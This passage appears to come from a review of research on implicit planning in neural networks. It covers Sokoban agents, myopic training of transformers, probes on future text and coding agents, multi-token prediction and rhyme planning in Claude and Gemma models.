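In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. They found that 59 of the 96 channels, which they call path channels, store future movements directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

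Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan two pushes through the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, then moves to a short-term channel.

To test whether these channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information the channels had stored from earlier moves. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they erased the stored information in the other 37 channels instead, and by 41.3% when they erased it in 37 randomly chosen path channels.

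A simplified example shows how a route forms. Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 6 of the same row, with nothing between them. The agent has to push the box right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The encoder first marks "right" at column 2, because the box is there, and at column 5, because a push from there would reach the target. The recurrent layers contain small grids of weights, called kernels, that copy a mark to an adjacent square. One kernel extends the route forward from column 2 to column 3, and another extends it backward from column 5 to column 4, which joins the two halves.

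Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them. Routes don't run through walls or targets because these add negative numbers to the path channels.

The same kernels can also undo a route. If the route runs into a wall, the negative number there spreads back along it and weakens it, until an alternative at an earlier junction can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a 20×20 level. When they made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels where part of a route had suddenly faded. The change stopped the fading in 85% of cases in long-term channels and 49% in short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other functions.

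When two routes for a box remain, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, and the strongest suppresses the rest. After the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

The kernels encode where a push in each direction will leave the box, which is part of a model of the game. The network learned this without being trained to predict the next board. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting points, so the procedure wasn't specific to one training run.

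### Does it compare plans by value?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded, for two reasons, that the network doesn't search. With a probe, they could read the network's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly, but they found no separate estimates for alternative plans. The thinking time a level needed also didn't track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

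The later findings make search more plausible because the network can hold two routes at once, weaken one that hits an obstacle and select the stronger. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the numbers in the path channels therefore act partly as values, estimating how good it would be to push a box in a given direction from a given square.

But these numbers don't reflect a route's length, even though every move reduces the reward. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two nearly complete routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the long one. When they left the long route three squares short instead, it chose the short one. It seems to take whichever route connects first. Shorter routes usually connect first because each update extends a route by only one square.

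The network therefore checks whether a route is possible but doesn't work out how much reward it would bring. That roughly meets Bush and colleagues' requirement that an agent evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. Whether it counts as search depends on how much evaluation search requires. It is closer to search than anything researchers have found in Leela, where nobody has identified the step that rejects a bad line. It is much cruder than MuZero's search, which estimates the return from every branch it tries.

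The explanation is also incomplete. It doesn't account for how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level can change the agent's route, and in one simple level the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target.

### How large does the network have to be?

A network with 1.29 million parameters, about one eighty-fifth as many as Leela's, learned to plan dozens of moves ahead, so implicit planning does not require a large network. An even smaller version, DRC(1,1), has 0.99 million parameters and one recurrent layer that runs once per move. It also has a readable plan that improves with thinking time, though it is less accurate, especially for distant moves.

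The network's design matters a great deal. Guez and colleagues tried a recurrent network whose memory had no grid layout. It solved only 74% of ordinary levels and did not improve with extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet with 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as DRC(3,3), but it solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with the DRC's 76.6%.

Even so, the ResNet had a plan. A probe could read its future pushes about as well as the DRC's, and the plan improved through its early and middle layers. The ResNet has no memory between moves, so it has to rebuild the plan at each move. Bush and colleagues found something similar in a 24-block ResNet and could redirect its routes by editing its activations. Planning therefore doesn't require recurrence either, though without it the network's depth limits how many times it can improve a plan.

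Some results do favour larger networks, even when the number of computational steps is the same. Bush and colleagues compared two agents that each apply nine layers per move. DRC(1,9) applies the same layer nine times, while DRC(9,1) applies nine different layers once each and so has more parameters. After equal training, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of new levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%.

A model's plans can also get longer without the model getting larger. DRC(3,3) was trained on small boards, and on larger ones its plans fade before they reach the target. It can solve zigzag mazes only up to 15×15 squares. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2, it solved mazes up to 25×25, with no new parameters or further training.

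Explicit search still helped on the hardest levels. Guez and colleagues' DRC(9,1) solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by the much smaller DRC(1,1) solved 94% but took ten hours.

Sokoban is unusually well suited to this kind of planning. Each future push happens at a particular square and directly affects only neighbouring squares, and the DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning by a DRC agent in Mini PacMan, a simplified maze game, but the evidence is from preliminary probing and the game is also played on a grid. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an environment without such a layout.

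## Do language models prepare for text they have not yet written?

The Sokoban agent's rewards depended on how a level turned out, so training could favour a push that helped only many moves later. A language model's initial training scores each next-token prediction against existing text, regardless of where the model's own text would have led. One might therefore expect the network to compute only what it needs to predict the next token.

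Later positions in a transformer use the activations of earlier ones, so training can reinforce a computation at one position that improves a prediction ten tokens later.

### How later tokens train earlier computation

In the notation of *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), the standard loss on a text of T tokens is

L_NTP = −Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} log p_t(x_{t+1}),

where p_t(x_{t+1}) is the probability the model gives, at position t, to the token that actually comes next. Training adjusts the parameters to lower this sum.

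In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine split that adjustment into two parts. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, but suppose each position i had its own copy, θ_i, and let ℓ_j be the expected loss at position j. The gradient of the total loss, which tells training how to change the parameters, is then

∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j.

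The terms with j = i adjust the computation at position i to improve the prediction at that position, and those with j > i adjust it to improve a later prediction.

A model's activations can end up helping it predict later tokens in two ways. In pre-caching, the model computes something to help predict later tokens, even though it is no use for the next one. For example, it might add up the first few numbers of a long sum before it reaches the equals sign. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, whatever helps most with the next token also happens to help with later ones. For example, a model that has recognised a text as a recipe can use that fact to predict both the next word and a word 50 tokens away.

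To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues used myopic training, which deletes every term with j > i. Training then treats activations from earlier positions as fixed numbers. The loss at each position can still train the model to make better use of those activations, but can't change how the model computes them, so the model never learns to prepare for later tokens. They call the resulting increase in loss the myopia gap. If the gap is small, the model gains little from learning to prepare, and breadcrumbs are enough.

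### Sines and sentences

They first built a task that rewards preparation. Each position n receives a random number x_n and a coin flip z_n, which is 1 with probability p. The correct output is

y_n = z_n Σ_{i=1}^{10} sin(10 x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n) x_n.

If the coin shows 0, the model repeats the current number, and if it shows 1, the model adds up the sines of the previous ten numbers. The sine of the current number is never needed at its own position. The easy way for a two-layer transformer to solve the task is to compute each sine in the first layer as the number arrives, then add up ten stored sines in the second. A model that doesn't compute the sines in advance has to compute all ten at once.

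With p at 0.3, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, while always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. With p at 0.01, any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being used, yet the ordinary model's error was only 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic one. Probes detected the sine of the current number in the ordinary model's activations after the first layer. Transformers can evidently learn to pre-cache information even when it is seldom needed. In a separate experiment on multiplication, Wu and colleagues found evidence that pre-caching also lets a model use meaningless filler tokens as extra computing time.

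Ordinary text gave a different result. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The average loss per token was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of context without learning to prepare. The myopic model did slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where there had been little chance to prepare, and worse after that.

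They also measured how much worse the ordinary model predicts the next token because its training also rewards helping with later ones. They froze the ordinary model and trained a new one to predict only the next token while reading the frozen model's past activations. The new model reached a loss of 3.26, only about 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so breadcrumbs (features computed for the next token that also happen to help with later ones) explain most of what a model of this size does.

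Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, each larger model lost more from myopic training. The researchers concluded that the larger models were "planning for the future" in a way that small models cannot.

The trend is suggestive, but the method was weaker here. Training the larger models from scratch would have needed far more data, so Wu and colleagues started from published checkpoints that had already undergone ordinary training. Myopic training therefore had to remove any existing pre-caching, and the larger models may simply have had more to remove in the same number of steps. The sequences were also 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not detect preparation for text further ahead than that.

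The gap also shouldn't be called a measure of planning, because a model can pre-cache without planning. A model that stores a sine for later use hasn't chosen any future step, and the stored number doesn't affect its current output. Planning can also occur without pre-caching. In the accountant example, representing "accountant" immediately makes "an" more likely, so the loss on "an" alone could teach a myopic model to do it. Myopic training removes only planning that helps with tokens after the next one.

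### What one hidden state reveals

Most research on this question tries to predict a trained model's future text from its current activations. In an early example, *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues tried to use the activations at a single token in GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, to predict the tokens two or more places ahead. At some layers, their predictions matched the model's own later predictions more than 48% of the time.

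As with the even-numbers example, this doesn't show that the model planned the later tokens. If a model always writes its most probable token, its prompt determines the entire response. Any complete record of the prompt then contains all the information needed to work out the response, even if the model hasn't worked out any of it. A probe too simple to work out the response itself may still be relying on something that correlates with the future text, such as the topic or the difficulty of the question.

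Comparing a probe with random guessing doesn't address this problem, so a better baseline is what someone could predict from the text so far, without access to the model's later layers.

### Whole responses and whole paragraphs

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict properties of a complete response from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They chose six properties:

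- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- the animal that the model would introduce into a story
- the option it would choose in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly

Dong and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. Small probes predicted all six properties better than chance, and were usually more accurate on the chat versions. The probes also kept some of their accuracy on new datasets, for example when trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another.

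Nearly all of these properties depend heavily on the prompt. A difficult problem takes more steps, and a story set by a pond is more likely to include a frog. A teacher could look at an exam question and make a fair guess at how long a student's answer will be and whether it will be right, even if the student hasn't planned it. Dong and colleagues compared the classification probes with random baselines, which don't rule out that the probes predict from the prompt in the same way, and they leave the question of causation to future work. Hanna and Ameisen later tested the animal task by intervention, and replacing the activations that predicted the animal seldom changed the animal in the story.

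Two other results fit this explanation. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were far worse than the probe's, so the models could not readily use the information even when asked for it. And in the animal and hard-question tasks, the probes were accurate at the start of the response, less accurate in the middle and accurate again near the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model outlines its answer, turns to local detail and then returns to the outline. But they trained the probes on activations from the prompt, which may encode information differently from activations in mid-sentence, and by the end of a response the text already written contains more evidence of what the probes are predicting.

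Within each of four model families, with sizes from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, probes predicted length and animal choice better in larger models. This pattern did not hold across families. Larger models may plan more, but they may also represent the prompt more clearly or respond to it more consistently, and either would make the probes more accurate.

*ParaScopes* used a more demanding baseline to test whether an entire upcoming paragraph could be recovered from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the line break before it. In one method, the researchers copied those activations into an otherwise blank prompt and let the model continue. In the other, they trained a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate decoder turned into text. As the baseline, they gave the model a blank prompt followed by the first few tokens of the real paragraph.

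On a similarity scale where unrelated text scored 0.20 and a rewrite with the full context scored 0.82, the copied activations scored 0.43, five revealed real tokens 0.50, and the linear map 0.55. The linear map got the general subject right, or nearly right, in 76% of cases, compared with 51% for ten revealed tokens. But it reproduced moderately detailed content in only 3% of cases, compared with 15% for the copied activations. When the researchers tried to recover an outline of the whole response from the activations at the end of the prompt, they usually got the subject but few details.

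None of the baselines included the original prompt, even though a paragraph usually shares its subject with the text before it. Activations that recorded only "this is an article about volcanoes" would do much better than a blank prompt. The copying method shows only that the model can use the information in the activations when nothing else is available. In the original context, it could get the same information from the prompt.

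The researchers also tested when this information appears in Gemma 2 9B, using prompts that asked for two paragraphs on unrelated subjects. Text generated from activations copied just before the line break had a similarity of 0.12 to the second subject, compared with 0.48 for activations copied at the line break. They took this as moderate evidence that the model attends mostly to the paragraph it is writing. However, a model given activations from mid-paragraph would finish that paragraph first, so the method could miss information about the next one.

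### Problems with a known solution

Puzzles give researchers more control because the correct future steps are known. *Unlocking the Future* (2024) used Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target arrangement. The researchers first trained two models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, on the task, and gave them the full starting and target arrangements and the correct earlier steps. Dong and colleagues summarise the findings as suggesting that the models consider several steps at once. Since the two arrangements largely determine the moves, finding later moves in the activations wouldn't by itself show that the model uses them to choose the current one. The extra training also makes it hard to draw conclusions about ordinary language models.

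Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes altogether. They trained small transformers with the GPT-3 Small architecture and compressed blocks of activations into a limited set of codes. They then measured how much the code for the prompt, Z_A, reveals about the code for a later output, Z_B. The measure is mutual information:

I(Z_A; Z_B) = Σ p(a,b) log [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

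where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. It is zero if knowing one code tells you nothing about the other. The compression matters because the full activations could reveal everything about the output, for the reason given above. The absolute values depend on how the compressor works, so the researchers only compare values within an experiment.

How far ahead the information reached depended on the task. On strings from an artificial grammar, where nearby symbols largely determine what can come next, the information fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token. In the other task, the prompt listed the connections in a random graph, and the model had to write a path from a start node to a goal. The prompt's code contained as much information about later nodes as about earlier ones, and sometimes more. In paths of four nodes, it contained more about the third node than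 the second. The network may have worked backwards from the goal, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also point out that there may simply be less uncertainty about the node next to the goal.

Their next experiment had the best control of any of these studies. Every graph contained two correct paths and a decoy that led nowhere useful. When a model wrote one correct path, the researchers tested whether its activations also contained information about the other. In the short version of the task, the prompt's code contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. In the longer version, which the model solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45.

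All three paths are in the prompt, so copying from it would not obviously favour one over another. The network must have begun to distinguish useful connections from useless ones before writing its first node. It could have done this without tracing whole paths, because connections that touch the start or the goal would stand out anyway. The result does not establish search, because it does not show that the network compared the two correct paths or that the unused one affected its choice.

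### Coding agents

The longest reported horizon is in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026). A coding agent is a language model that works through a programming task in steps, reading files, changing code and running tests. Silva and colleagues recorded 22,714 attempts at 1,231 tasks by agents built on two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. They trained linear probes to predict whether the program would pass its tests some number of steps later.

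They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen passing program above a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5. For Laguna, the AUC for the current program was about 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.82 on the other. For programs 25 steps ahead, it fell to about 0.55 and 0.65. It then levelled off at roughly 0.52 and 0.60, out to 50 steps ahead.

Silva and colleagues describe this as agents anticipating their future edits, but the probes predict only whether the tests will pass, not what the agent will change. The typical attempt had 52 steps and only two edits, and each program kept its pass/fail label until the next edit. A probe that detects whether the current program works would therefore often be right about the program 25 steps later, because the agent hadn't changed it. Task difficulty would also help the probe, since an agent that is struggling now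 will probably still be struggling later.

Retraining the probes on shuffled labels, as a control, brought the AUC down to 0.5. This shows that the signal wasn't an artifact of the probes, but it doesn't distinguish anticipation from the persistence of the current outcome or the difficulty of the task. To distinguish them, Silva and colleagues would have had to test the probes on cases where an edit changes the outcome, and compare them with a prediction based on the current outcome and the task description. Coding agents also write out much of their reasoning as they go. If an agent has written "next I will fix the parser", its activations will reflect a plan that is already in the text. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the agents use the information the probes detected.

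A horizon of 25 steps is not comparable with the Sokoban network's 50 moves, because the Sokoban probes identified particular pushes, which researchers could then alter. The nearest equivalent for language models is finding a specific upcoming word and altering it, as researchers have done with rhymes.

### Training on several future tokens at once

If next-token training only encourages preparation indirectly, a developer can ask for it directly. In multi-token prediction, a model learns to predict several upcoming tokens from each position. The usual design, according to *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), has one shared network and a separate output head for each future token. The aims are faster generation and better short-term planning. With h_t for the shared network's output at position t, the model treats the probability of the next k tokens as

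P(x_{t+1}, …, x_{t+k} | x_{≤t}) = Π_{i=1}^{k} P(x_{t+i} | h_t).

The product means that each head's prediction does not depend on which tokens the other heads choose. If a sentence were equally likely to continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", the heads would give "New Angeles" a probability of one quarter. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, avoids this by predicting the tokens in sequence, but it was trained to predict only one token beyond the next.

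During training, the extra predictions add a term to the loss:

L = L_NTP + λ L_MTP,

where λ sets how much the later tokens count. This training puts information about later tokens into the activations on purpose, so finding it there is no longer evidence that a model has learned to plan. The better test is whether the model makes better choices.

The extra task also competes with the original one. Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) note in *LightMTP* that earlier work found multi-token prediction harmful in models below about 3 billion parameters. They suggest a lighter version, in which a small added network uses the activations at the current position to predict the model's own activations, two thirds of the way up the network, at up to four positions later. It doesn't have to predict the later tokens themselves. The added network increases the parameter count by at most 1%, and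 developers discard it after training.

They compared this with other methods in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, they trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. All the multi-token methods in the table predict four positions ahead, except Future Summaries, which predicts a summary of the remaining text made by a second model that processes the text backwards.

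| Training method | Perplexity per byte (lower is better) | Average score on 22 language tasks | Countdown puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 1.683 | 40.43 | 46.4% |
| Extra transformer layer per token (Meta) | 1.712 | 39.31 | 51.4% |
| Extra linear head per token (Meta) | 1.698 | 39.89 | 55.8% |
| Sequential modules (DeepSeek) | 1.762 | 35.81 | 55.4% |
| Future Summaries | 1.685 | 40.25 | 34.9% |
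| LightMTP, all four positions | 1.683 | 40.30 | 54.0% |
| LightMTP, fourth position only | 1.684 | 40.13 | 55.5% |

The methods that predict actual tokens all made next-token prediction worse, even though they trained on 12% to 21% more text. LightMTP made it almost no worse. The DeepSeek result probably makes that method look worse than it is. Czinczoll and colleagues used three extra tokens with λ at 1, whereas DeepSeek-V3 used one extra token and a λ of 0.3, later reduced to 0.1.

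To put the trade-off in one number, they define

anticipation cost = (increase in next-token loss) / (gain in a probe's accuracy on later tokens).

Four versions of LightMTP had the lowest costs. The costs of the DeepSeek-style method and Future Summaries were about a hundred times that of the best version. Adding a loss term that kept the activations at different positions distinct helped probes read later tokens more accurately, but made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Training on a few future tokens with Meta's linear heads made the next few tokens much easier to read, but tokens 12 or more places ahead became harder to read than in an ordinary model.

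The number game Countdown gives some evidence that certain training methods help models make better choices. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the target is 24. Starting with 4 − 3 = 1 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which can't make 24. Starting with 1 × 2 = 2 leaves 2, 3 and 4, which multiply to 24. Models trained with LightMTP and with Meta's and DeepSeek's methods kept the target reachable more often than the ordinary model did, on targets they had not seen in training. Czinczoll and colleagues conclude that these models plan ahead. Planning would produce this behaviour, but so could learning which kinds of opening tend to work, and the researchers did not look for the later equations inside the network or alter them.

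Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared the internal effects of the two kinds of training. On their longer path-finding task, multi-token training raised accuracy from 60% to 85%, and the activations contained somewhat more information about the unused correct path. On the shorter task, it slightly lowered both accuracy and the amount of this information. Across all their experiments, they found no consistent difference in how far ahead the two kinds of model planned.

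## Do language models choose a word first and then write towards it?

When a language model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, the last word has to rhyme and also make sense. The model could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme first and then pick earlier words that lead up to it. Rhymes give researchers a specific future word to look for, remove or replace.

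### The rabbit couplet

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that an important part of the computation happened at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected improvisation, with features for the rhyme and features for the subject combining at the last moment to produce "rabbit".

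They found this using an attribution graph, which traces the steps that led a model to one particular output. They first trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features. The graph shows which of these features were active on the prompt and estimates how much each one raised or lowered the others. Here, "grab it" activates features for its closing sound. Those activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, which make "rabbit" more likely at the end of the second line.

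The graph describes the substitute, which only approximates Haiku. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why attention moved information from one place to another. The graph is therefore a hypothesis, which Lindsey and colleagues tested by changing the features in Haiku itself.

### Changing the planned word

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Haiku end the line with "habit" instead. Suppressing "habit" as well and injecting a feature for "green", taken from another poem, made "green" a likely ending.

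They then tried the same intervention at other positions in the text, and it worked only at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere could hardly have had an effect. The injected "green" feature is more informative, because if it simply made the model more likely to say "green", it should have worked at other positions too. It didn't, which suggests that the model looks up the planned word at the line break.

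The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to suit "habit". The representation of "rabbit" therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, forward and backward planning.

Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the second line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Haiku normally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line about "a timid hare", so the intervention conveyed the meaning but not the exact word.

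The 70% figure measures how often Haiku used a planned word that researchers had inserted, not how often it plans a word on its own. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", so Haiku would have been unlikely to choose it unprompted. The researchers found features for naturally planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, either the model wasn't planning or the substitute model had no feature for the planned word.

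Results from open models are mixed. Maar and colleagues could change both the rhyme and the words leading to it by steering at the end of the first line, but Ma and Rui found only one model, Gemma-3-27B, that relied on information it had stored at the line break.

### The Jacobian lens

A second group at Anthropic found a planned rhyme with a method that needs no substitute model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to identify the words that a model is inclined to say, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one matrix for each layer ℓ:

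J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t} ].

Here h_{ℓ,t} denotes the activations at layer ℓ and position t. The derivative measures how a small change to them would alter the final layer's activations at position t′, where t′ is t or a later position. E is the average over positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Multiplying a set of activations by J_ℓ and passing the result to the model's output stage gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, the lens picks out what generally makes the model likely to say a word, rather than what does so only in a particular passage.

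Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of this second line, the lens already showed "fight". The researchers then swapped "fight" for "light" in the activations h. Let V contain the directions for the two words, and let c contain the amount of each one present in h. The edited activations are

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

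where σ exchanges the two amounts. If h contained 3 units of "fight" and 0.5 of "light" (invented numbers), it would now contain 0.5 of "fight" and 3 of "light", with everything else unchanged. The model then wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The change from "coming" to "morning" is the evidence of backward planning, since the model chooses that word before it reaches the rhyme.

The researchers made this swap at every position, not only at the line break. The result therefore shows that the model was using "fight" when it chose "coming", but not that it relied on a plan stored at the start of the line. "Light" might also make "morning" more likely simply because the two words often occur together.

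Gurnee and colleagues ruled out a similar problem for factual questions. When they asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so the model seems to use "spider" to work out "8", rather than the "spider" direction already containing some of the answer. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The method therefore often works on factual questions, but these percentages don't measure how often it changes rhymes.

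The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position in Sonnet 4.5, except those for words the model was about to say. Its sonnets then scored well below those of an unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, while its scores on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Losing planned rhymes could explain part of the drop, but the result doesn't isolate rhyme, because a sonnet also needs metre and a developing subject, and the same treatment badly damaged translation and summarising.

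The lens also identifies only words that are single tokens, and it lists them without showing how they fit together. "Fight" could be the planned ending of the line or just the subject of a poem about a soldier. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, concludes that the lens is an imperfect approximation of whatever internal space the model uses, and that the model doesn't always use that space. *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* describes a failed attempt to reproduce the method on a much smaller, older model. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied large models and leave open whether small ones have similar representations, so the failure may be due more to GPT-2 than to the lens.

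### Editing a description of the activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to the rabbit couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

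The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed activations from both versions, took the difference Δ, and added it to the model's activations at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where ‖h‖ is the size of h, and α sets the strength of the steering. At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the output was odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

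Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their steering of Opus may have made "mouse" more likely in general without changing a plan, because the edited description contained that word. They also replaced the activations at the line break with ones reconstructed from the edited description, which had no effect on Opus. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The experiment therefore supports the original finding about Haiku more clearly than it supports the claim about Opus. The plan in Opus may have its main effect at a different layer or be spread over several positions.

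The descriptions are also unreliable. Some refer to lines of verse that were never in the prompt. The model that writes them is a full language model, so it could infer "rabbit" from traces of "carrot" and "grab it" in the activations, even if Opus had not yet come up with a rhyme. Researchers keep probes simple to avoid the same problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, states without qualification that Opus 4.6 plans the rhyme, but these experiments don't establish that.

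### A model that improvises

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to an instruction-tuned version (one trained further to follow requests) of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model generated "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit".

They used two tests to decide whether the model had planned "habit". A feature passes the first if a later word ranks near the top when they run the feature's direction through the model's output stage. The second is the suppression test described earlier, which checks whether the feature already shapes the text leading up to that word. If a feature passes the first test but matters only immediately before the model writes the word, they call it improvisation.

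Testing every feature at every position of a 100-token prompt would take more than 40 million tests. So the researchers started with the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position that best explained the model's next token, and tested related ones together.

The researchers found no planning at any point in the line. One group of features responded to the sounds in "grab it" and another to the idea of compulsion, as in "had to". The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku. The result is stronger than a failure to find a plan, because the researchers located the "habit" features and saw when they took effect. "Crunchy habit" reads as though the model found the rhyme late, but Haiku's comparison of hunger to a starving rabbit is also a little awkward.

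The two models differ in size and training, and the two groups used different methods, so the contrast doesn't show that Haiku plans because it is larger. The features that Nainani and colleagues used came from an auxiliary network trained on the version of Gemma without instruction tuning, so they may not fit the tuned version perfectly.

### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues also tested Gemma on 60 short Python exercises that the tuned model could solve. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36. They found no clear rule for when the model planned, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. Three of the planned cases were:

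| Exercise | Token the model is choosing | Later token already represented | Result of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort pairs by their second item | a comma | "1", the position of the second item | The model closes the bracket and never specifies the second item |
| Calculate the nth tetrahedral number | an opening bracket | "2", from the factor (n + 2) | The model switches to a different, incorrect formula |
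| Make the largest number from some digits | "digits" | "sort" | The model never sorts the digits |

The tetrahedral number example shows that a feature can pass both tests without being a plan. The researchers trace the plan for "2" back to a feature that is active on the word "find" in the instructions, which ask for a function to find the nth tetrahedral number. The model reads from left to right, so at "find" it hasn't yet read what the function has to find, and the feature can't be a plan for the formula. Suppressing the feature still changed the next token and removed the "2", so it passed both tests. The "sort" example is more convincing because the feature appears in a later layer and after the model has read the whole task.

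The researchers then tried the base model, which has had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures were randomly distributed among the 24 exercises, all six would be in the planned group only about 1% of the time. The difference is probably not due to chance, but the planned exercises may simply be harder.

The base model does seem to plan, but sometimes for the wrong token. In the tetrahedral exercise, it represented both "2" and a minus sign, and produced the incorrect formula 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. In the digits exercise, it planned for "max" and never sorted. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of target and does not create planning. Both examples fit this conclusion, but two examples are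 weak evidence.

### How much of a plan is one word?

A sceptic could accept all the results from Haiku and still say that the model plans very little. Rhyme is an unusually strong constraint. Few common words rhyme with "grab it", and the mention of a carrot makes "rabbit" an obvious choice. A model that has learned to predict verse would benefit from having the rhyme ready early, and it could still write the rest of the line one word at a time.

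Much of this seems right. The Haiku experiments found a representation of the line's last word but none of the steps leading to it, such as an intention to begin with "His hunger" and then make a comparison. The model could choose each word using only the text so far and the one word it holds in advance. Injecting "green" changes the structure of the whole line, but this doesn't require a plan for the whole line, because the held word can influence the choice of every word before it. The Sokoban network, by contrast, represents a series of pushes as well as the target.

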